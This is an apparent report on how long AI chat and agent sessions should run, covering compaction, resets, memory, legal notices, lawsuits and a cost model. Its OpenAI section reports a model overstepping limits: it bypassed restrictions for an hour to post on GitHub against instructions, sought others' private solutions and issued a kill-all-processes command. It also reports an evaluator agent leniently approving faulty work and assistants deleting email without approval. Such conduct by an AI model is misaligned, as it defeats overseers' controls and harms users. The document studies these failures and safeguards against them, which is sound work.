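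Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) reported that Microsoft had significantly curtailed the chatbot's threats, existential meltdowns and declarations of love. But the cap was probably not the only reason. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself at about the same time, which would have made existential meltdowns less likely. Within six weeks, Microsoft had raised the cap above the 15 questions at which it had first reported problems. Either the model had improved by then, or the other restrictions were preventing much of the strange behavior.

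Users could no longer follow a subject for more than a few exchanges, and many asked for longer chats so that they could search more effectively. Microsoft had defended the cap by noting that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages, or 25 turns if a turn is two messages. The company gave no figure for chats of between six and 24 turns, which the cap also cut short. Microsoft had also acknowledged in its first review that some people were chatting for entertainment, and these users were not looking for an answer.

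At first, people also couldn't easily tell when the chat would end. Microsoft added a turn counter and colored signals under each reply to show how close the chat was to a forced reset. An operator who sets a limit should do the same, so that users can save what they need before the chat resets.

Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically have found these "long and intricate chat sessions". Yue's small test inbox had the same limitation three years later.

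By September 2023 the cap hardly mattered. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30", in posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. He said the limit mainly served to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. He added that software could detect topic changes automatically, but that this would take an extra model call and slow the product down. For a chatbot that answers unrelated questions, a change of topic is the natural point to reset, because the next question doesn't depend on the earlier conversation.

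### Handover files for coding agents

A programming project can't fit into five turns, so an agent that works on one across several sessions needs a way to pass on its progress. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context.)

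Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the rest. An initializer agent sets up the project, and after that a coding agent makes a limited amount of progress in each session. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists what the sessions share:

- a list of the features the finished program needs
- a file that tracks progress
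- the project's version history, which records every change to the code

These files address two failures. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving broken, undocumented code. Later sessions sometimes found a half-built program and declared it finished, a mistake that is easier to catch with a feature list because the list shows what is still missing. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* also describes a startup script that launches the program and runs basic tests, so a new session can check whether the code works before adding to it. These tests serve the same purpose as checking the mailbox assistant's first action.

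The files in these accounts record what to build and how much of it is done. They have no obvious place for a limit on how the agent may work, such as a ban on using the internet, and this is the kind of instruction that summaries of coding sessions lose most often. An operator can add a file of standing rules, but the harness should load it automatically at the start of each session.

### Models that hurry to finish

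Anthropic also used resets because some models began to wrap up their work early as they approached what they took to be the limit of their context window, a habit the company calls context anxiety. The habit was strong enough in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction alone did not produce good results on long tasks, and resets became essential. Anthropic doesn't explain why the habit persisted after compaction had freed space in the context window. Perhaps the summary still made the job look like it was at a late stage.

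The hurry had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the team tried. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight." The team removed them and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the team also stopped dividing the work into separate stages, and the agent that wrote the code ran coherently for more than two hours.

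Within a few months, Anthropic went from relying on resets to doing without them in this harness. It dropped them because the newer models finished their work properly, but neither post reports whether the agents kept to their rules. The posts therefore don't show that resets are unnecessary for an operator who uses them to protect a standing rule.

To find out which parts of the harness were still needed, an engineer at Anthropic first cut it back drastically, but performance dropped and he couldn't tell which missing part had caused the drop. He then removed one component at a time and compared the results. An operator could test a reset policy the same way whenever a new model arrives, measuring compliance instead of the quality of the finished program.

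Anthropic's service for hosted agents also keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Compaction and resets therefore don't have to erase anything permanently, though the agent may not know what to look for.

### Separate agents with their own contexts

An operator can also divide a task among several agents, so that no single history has to hold all of it. Anthropic's March 2026 harness uses three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it and reports faults. They communicate by writing files.

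In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for finished work. One stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria. This handover is much stricter than a summary because the evaluator can test each criterion.

The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment before it was useful. In early runs, it found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. An operator who wants a model to check handover notes should expect similar leniency and probably not give that job to the model that wrote them.

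The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent on the same request. It produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This single comparison is weak evidence about the effect of separate contexts, because the planning and testing could account for the whole difference.

The mailbox assistant could divide the work more simply between two agents. The first would read the emails and list suggestions. Once the employee approved the list, the second would receive only that list and the standing rules. It would not read the hundreds of emails that might dilute a rule, or a hostile email that tried to change one. The first agent would have no deletion tool, so if it drifted, it could make bad suggestions but couldn't delete anything.

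### Resets compared with compaction

No published experiment seems to compare resets with compaction on the same tasks. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 needed resets but gives no scores with and without them. It does say that resets make the software more complicated, use extra tokens and add delay. Salle and colleagues leave the comparison with fresh-context agents to future work.

Zhang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5 that relied on compaction. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. They got better results by having the model keep the text outside its context window, inspect it with code and call itself on parts of it. Sun and colleagues also got better results than summarizing, with an agent that branches off to do a subtask and brings back only a short result.

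These findings support giving each piece of work its own context, at least when the task depends on many scattered details. But the tests supplied the long text at the start and scored only the answers. They did not measure whether a system follows rules that an employee sets during a session, so a system could do very well on both benchmarks and still delete email without permission.

An operator could run the missing comparison with modest resources. The software would copy each long session at the same point and continue one copy from an automatic summary and the other from a checked handover note. The two would be the same length, because a longer note might do better only by having more room for the rules. Both copies would receive the same probe. A third copy, continued from the automatic summary plus the pinned rules, would show whether the reset does anything beyond restoring those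 rules.

### Break reminders and the laws that require them

Some products interrupt long sessions for the user's benefit. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) announced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks". The reminder is a pop-up telling users they have been chatting for a while and asking whether it's a good time for a break. It has two buttons, and users who press "Keep chatting" continue the same conversation with the same history.

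California and New York require periodic notices from companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a person's social needs or sustain a relationship with them. The table sets out the wording in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025):

| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
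| When | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing interaction |
| Content | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human |
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |

Only California's notice has to suggest a break. New York's law requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, although the governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". The law also doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins, as Mondaq points out, so an operator has to decide whether a user who returns from a two-hour dinner break is starting a new one.

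The penalties differ too. In California, a person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's rule would not cover the mailbox assistant, because it excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, productivity or its own operations.

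California amended its law on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The bill, which OpenAI supported, will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators will have to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

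The bill in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) amends the code section that contains the three-hour notice. Its title contains no urgency declaration, and ordinary California laws signed in September take effect no earlier than the following January 1. The 2025 wording therefore still applies in December 2026, but operators should check the amended section before relying on that wording in 2027.

None of these notices clears the model's history. Three hours is also long compared with the sessions in drift tests. Someone who sends a message every minute will have sent 180 before the first periodic notice, 12 times the length at which Microsoft saw problems in Bing. Even a time limit that ends the chat wouldn't clear the history if the user can reopen the same conversation the next day.

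An operator could offer a new session when the reminder appears. If the user accepts, the software would carry over the standing rules and a short note. This would give the user a natural place to stop and let the model start again with a short history.

### Memory carried across sessions

Many agents can now keep notes from one session to the next. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, describes a research agent that compares animals used to study aging. The agent writes its findings to files outside the context window and rereads them after a reset, so a second session doesn't have to find out again which vertebrate has the shortest life. The model decides what to write in the storage that the operator provides.

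The same mechanism can undo a reset. Suppose the mailbox assistant has begun to drift and, after one approval, writes to memory, "The employee likes newsletters deleted without being asked." The operator notices the drift and starts a new session, where the assistant reads that sentence before anything else. The mistake, which was one line among hundreds of emails in the old session, is now one of a few sentences at the start of a short history, so it looks like a standing rule. A hostile email could have the same effect if the assistant saved part of it as a useful fact.

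Operators can test for this by sending the same probe in two kinds of new session, one with the stored memory and one without:

carryover = C(fresh, memory off) − C(fresh, memory on)

If compliance is 95 percent without memory and 85 percent with it, the stored notes lower compliance by ten percentage points, and resetting more often won't fix that. As in the drift test, detecting a difference of that size takes about 140 sessions with memory and 140 without. The sessions with memory should use notes from real long sessions, since a nearly empty memory has little to carry over.

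Anthropic has described a process it calls "dreaming", in which Claude organizes its memory and corrects mistakes in it. This may catch a wrong fact, such as an animal's lifespan, but a false record of an employee's permission is harder to catch because nothing in the entry shows that the employee never gave it. Permissions are therefore safer in the approval record. When an operator resets a session because of bad behavior, the software should also set aside memory entries from that session until someone has reviewed them.

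Deleting all earlier messages can be a mistake. If a person in distress opens a new chat, the model no longer has the messages that would have made it careful. For this reason, OpenAI uses safety summaries to carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

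## Deciding how long a session may run

The developer, the operator and the user share the decision about how long a session may run. The developer sells a model with a context window of a certain size, the operator can stop sessions well short of that limit, and the user can close the chat at any point. Each lacks information that another has. The developer can test a model at 900,000 tokens before selling it, but only the firm that deploys the mailbox assistant knows how much harm a wrongly deleted email would do.

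### Who decides what

| Choice | Who makes it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum window | Developer | The size |
| Price of long requests | Developer | The rates |
| Training for long sessions | Developer | Occasional descriptions, few figures |
| Default compaction threshold | Developer, or the maker of the agent software | Often the number, seldom the reason |
| Cap on turns or tokens | Operator | Little, apart from cases like Bing's caps in 2023 |
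| Standing rules and checks | Operator | Usually nothing |
| Subscription plan | User, or the employer who pays | The terms |
| When to stop | User | Hardly anything |

Leading developers publish the size of their models' context windows, but none seems to publish how often its model still follows a standing rule at that length, which would be the most useful number for setting a session limit. An operator who sets one has to measure this rate or guess.

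Developers can also change an operator's limit without meaning to. Until March 2026, requests to Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 above 200,000 tokens needed a special header. Anthropic then began accepting these requests without the header and applied its normal rate limits at every length. Operators who had relied on the 200,000-token ceiling to end sessions lost it without changing their code. It is safer for operators to set a cap in their own software.

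Users have less say over session length than they appear to in the table. An employee works with whatever plan the firm bought. A ChatGPT user gets a reminder to take a break during "very long sessions", but OpenAI doesn't specify how long that is.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, is the fullest public account of a developer making this kind of decision. It concerns a general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, then paused access after the model did things that tests before deployment had not caught.

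One internal evaluation was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the contest's own instructions, which were to submit on GitHub, and spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have kept it from posting there.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked information, a faster way to train a small model, was harmless, but a client list would have been just as hard to take back.

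In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The approval check on the mailbox assistant's deletion tool works because a single action breaks the rule, so it would do little against a breach that takes forty harmless-looking actions.

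Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents, on the principle that test runs should be as long as real ones.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole run so far, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It let users see more of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

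OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained for this stayed aligned for longer. Outside researchers measured the same decline on much shorter histories. But OpenAI doesn't give failure rates or the length at which the decline begins, so an operator can't use the finding to set a cap on session length. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the model's input. A run that lasts for days has presumably been through many compactions, so the forgetting could come from deletion, dilution or both.

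There is less evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but gives no count. Replays are also an imperfect test because the model doesn't always try the same thing twice. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. The machine was already stuck, so perhaps little would have been lost.

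OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It doesn't give the number of runs, which determines how much a clean record can rule out. It admitted that the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and interrupted users too often, so closer monitoring brings false alarms.

When a model forgot instructions on long runs, OpenAI changed the training, the supervision and the number of people with access, but did not set a shorter limit on runs.

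### Length, persistence and capability

The new model ran for longer than earlier ones, but it also gave up less easily and was better at finding weaknesses, so this case does not prove that long sessions make models disobedient.

Length may have mattered least in the GitHub incident. According to OpenAI, earlier models were less persistent and ended up "giving up on the PR part" (the public submission). So they apparently also tried to post their results publicly, and stopped when they couldn't. If so, they resolved the conflict between the two instructions just as badly as the new model, which kept trying for an hour and succeeded in posting.

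Long runs also add risk without any drift. Suppose a model has the same small chance h of an unwanted action at every step. The chance of at least one such action in n steps is

1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>

If h is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.5 percent for a session of 50 steps and 39 percent for a run of 5,000, even though the model in this example is as likely to obey at step 5,000 as at step 1. Splitting the run into a hundred sessions of 50 steps would leave the overall chance at 39 percent, because the total number of steps is the same. A session cap reduces only the part of the risk that grows with the length of the history.

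If an agent's persistence or capability is causing incidents, shortening sessions will lead to more restarts and roughly the same number of incidents. An operator can address persistence with, for example, a rule that the agent must return to the user after its second failed attempt. Problems caused by capability require stronger barriers around whatever the agent must not touch.

A tester could separate the causes by placing the same obstacle at step 10 of some runs and step 2,000 of others. For a given model, the difference in results between the two depths is the effect of length. The number of attempts before the model stops measures persistence, and the share of attempts that succeed measures capability. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

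Other decisions from the summer of 2026 had even less to do with length. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI stopped a large training run in August because its Astra models might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

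### Behavior tests in system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. Anthropic treats long context as an ability in its 2026 cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, it lists long context among the capabilities it evaluated, next to software engineering and reasoning. The Claude Fable 5 card (Anthropic, 2026) includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period and is scored on the money it makes. A model could score well while ignoring a limit on what it may buy.

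Anthropic also runs multi-turn safety evaluations, which its summary for Claude Opus 4.7 describes as extended conversations meant to draw out a concerning behavior through gradual escalation, reframing and changes of context. Its policy experts read the transcripts as well as the scores. These are good tests of how a model handles a persistent user, but the description doesn't specify a length in tokens, and a persistent user doesn't need many. Twenty turns of 500 tokens each would fill 1 percent of a million-token window.

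Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports multi-turn behavior similar to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons help a customer decide whether to upgrade but not how long a session may run, because two models can score equally in short conversations and then decline at very different rates as the conversations get longer.

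Anthropic also found that the system prompt of its own chat product, claude.ai, improves how Opus 5 handles harmful requests. Operators who build their own products on the model write different system prompts, so they don't automatically get that benefit. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In the padding test described earlier, a protective system prompt did worse than none once enough text had accumulated.

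OpenAI's May 2026 results for long conversations came without lengths, and its July account gives none for the new tests. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash states a window of up to 1 million tokens, which sets the distance that its behavior tests would have to cover. For any of these documents, an operator can make the same calculation:

coverage = length of the longest behavior test ÷ length of the window

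Most of these independent studies tested only a small part of the context window. Gamage's longest sessions cover 3.5 percent of a million-token window, and Wang and colleagues measured compliance in full histories that cover 10 percent. Hadeliya and colleagues reached 80 percent, but only for refusals and only with one small model from 2025. If a developer reports a safety result without stating the session length, it is safer to treat the result as evidence about short conversations.

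### Lawsuits over long conversations

Courts may make part of this decision. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds in its *Litigation Case Study* the allegation that ChatGPT kept the conversation going while self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold.

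OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still fail in some of the conversations in between.

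On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also wrote there that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it cares less about time spent than about being helpful. The acknowledgment may matter in court, since a failure-to-warn claim depends partly on what a company knew or could have known. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness but did not say when.

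The Raines describe months of use, so a cap on session length would have addressed only part of what they allege. Their complaint that ChatGPT did not end the conversation points to a different control, which would stop a session based on what the user has written. California's coming time limits for minors depend only on length.

The number of suits has grown quickly. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 of them and stayed them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among the cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and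 contributed to psychological decline. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, traces the cases to one model, GPT-4o. If that is right, GPT-4o's training could explain more of the harm than the length of the conversations does.

By December 1, 2026, the group of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free the company from the strict standards of product liability. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

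One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias wrote about suicide in late March. If the dates are right, the conversation took place seven months after OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations, and shortly before it reported the improvements of May 2026.

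In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to it. In April a judge let the suit go ahead alongside one that the mother's estate had filed in state court (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) follows the docket).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and rushed releases with too little testing. They also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Only some of these allegations concern long sessions. Much of the rest is about children's data,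 which is also the subject of a proposed class action from the same week.

OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so these courts don't have to divide responsibility between a developer and an operator. A suit over a chatbot that a business built on another company's model would raise that question, and the answer might depend on who set the session length and who tested it.

### A worked decision for the mailbox assistant

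Suppose the firm runs the mailbox assistant in 1,000 sessions a month. In each session, the assistant reads 160,000 tokens of email over 20 calls, about as much as the inbox held in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The firm can keep the full history, compact it once at 100,000 tokens, or compact it and restate the employee's rule right afterward.

The monthly cost of each policy is

N × (T + v × D)

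where N is the number of sessions, T the cost of tokens per session, v the share of sessions in which the assistant deletes email without approval, and D the harm from one such session. On Claude Opus 5.5 with caching, T is about $1.10 with the full history and $1.00 with one compaction, including the summary. Restating a 50-token rule adds a small fraction of a cent.

The values of v come from the experiment, which found 0 failures per 100 sessions before compaction, 30 after it, and 13 after compaction with the rule restated. Zero failures in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so the table shows the full history at both 0 and 3 percent. The two values of D are invented. $5 covers ten minutes of an employee's time to restore email from the trash, and $200 is for email that nobody can restore.

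| Policy | Tokens | Sessions with unapproved deletions | Total if D is $5 | Total if D is $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, at 0% | $1,100 | 0 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Full history, at 3% | $1,100 | 30 | $1,250 | $7,100 |
| Compaction, rule restated | $1,000 | 130 | $1,650 | $27,000 |
| Compaction only | $1,000 | 300 | $2,500 | $61,000 |

Keeping the full history is cheapest at either level of harm. Each month, compaction saves the firm about $110 in tokens but, even with the rule restated, leads to 100 to 130 more sessions with unapproved deletions. It therefore saves money overall only if each of those sessions causes less than about a dollar of harm.

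Token prices hardly affect this. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens in June 2026. That is two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. At that price, with the same caching discount, compaction would save $270 a month, and the break-even harm would be about $2. Sampling error in the failure rates doesn't matter much either. Even if one treats the sessions as independent, the 13 failures are compatible with a true rate of roughly 7 to 21 percent, but keeping the full history is the better choice anywhere in that range as long as its own failure rate is 3 percent or lower.

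The assumption that could reverse the answer, if wrong, is that the assistant never breaks the rule in full-history sessions. Compaction with the rule restated becomes cheaper once the assistant breaks the rule in more than about 11 percent of those sessions if D is $5, or 13 percent if D is $200. The zero rate comes from only 20 separate runs, too few to rule out a rate of 14 percent, and all of them stopped near 100,000 tokens. The model in the experiment has a 128,000-token window, so the firm would have to use a different model to keep 160,000 tokens, and that model's rate is unknown.

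The firm can find this out cheaply. If it runs 22 full-history sessions on copies of real mailboxes and sees no unapproved deletions, it can rule out a rate of 13 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence. The tokens cost about $24. Ruling out a rate of 3 percent takes 99 clean sessions and costs about $110, the same amount compaction saves in a month.

The answer is less certain for longer sessions. In the 900,000-token session priced earlier, compacting four times saves $6 on Opus 5.5 and $33 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If each compaction carried an independent 13 percent risk even with the rule restated, 43 percent of sessions would include an unapproved deletion. The break-even harm would then be $14 on Opus 5.5 and $77 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that puts the harm at $50 should therefore keep the full history on Opus 5.5 and compact on GPT-6.2 Astra, only because the two developers charge differently.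 This still assumes that the rule holds perfectly for 900,000 tokens, which is a much riskier assumption than at 160,000.

A program that blocks unapproved deletions makes most of this unnecessary. It makes v zero for every policy, so the firm can compact and keep the $110. The firm would then choose a session length based on the quality of the suggestions and how well the assistant follows rules that no program can check, such as "leave anything from my sister off the list". For those rules, the firm can cap sessions at the longest length it has tested and raise the cap only after further testing. It can also begin, as OpenAI did, with a few employees whose sessions someone reviews.

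### Competition and customers' gains

The Raine family's lawyer told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI had released an unsafe chatbot too early to get ahead of competitors. The evidence on long sessions gives that suspicion some support. OpenAI's own tests missed failures that appeared once people used a long-running model. Anthropic removed the price premium, the separate rate limits and the special header for long requests all at once, and cited a recall score but no measure of rule-following. Million-token windows went on sale before anyone had published how well models follow rules at that length.

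But no customer could use the model that OpenAI paused. A company that cared only about speed could have kept its staff on the model and said nothing. The lack of published results also doesn't prove that developers aren't testing, since they may keep their figures private. Competition also gives developers a reason to test, because a developer whose agents delete customers' mail will lose business.

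Customers do benefit from longer windows, though how much depends on the work. One customer that Anthropic quotes describes an in-house lawyer who puts five versions of a 100-page partnership agreement into one session. At 500 words a page, that is about 330,000 tokens, more than the old window could hold. The lawyer might ask a dozen questions and finish, and the model can only answer them, so the longer window causes almost no loss of control in that case.

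Another customer investigates failures in large computer systems and wants every signal and working theory in view from the first alert to the repair. These sessions are long, and an agent that carries out the repair can do damage. By the same arithmetic, if the full history saves an engineer an hour worth $100 and the agent breaks a rule in 3 percent of sessions, the session is worth running if the average breach costs less than about $3,300. If the agent breaks a rule in 13 percent of sessions, the limit falls to about $770. An outage caused by a careless repair could easily cost more than either amount.

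So customers gain enough to justify long windows for reading, and for agents whose mistakes do little harm or are blocked. For agents that can do expensive damage, customers can't know whether the gain is enough, because developers don't publish v at those lengths. The charge that competition has led developers to lengthen windows faster than they test them is strongest for these agents. A developer could answer it by releasing compliance rates with its next window and setting the default compaction threshold below the length at which those rates fall. The charge would be hard to answer if a developer had such figures and set a higher default anyway.
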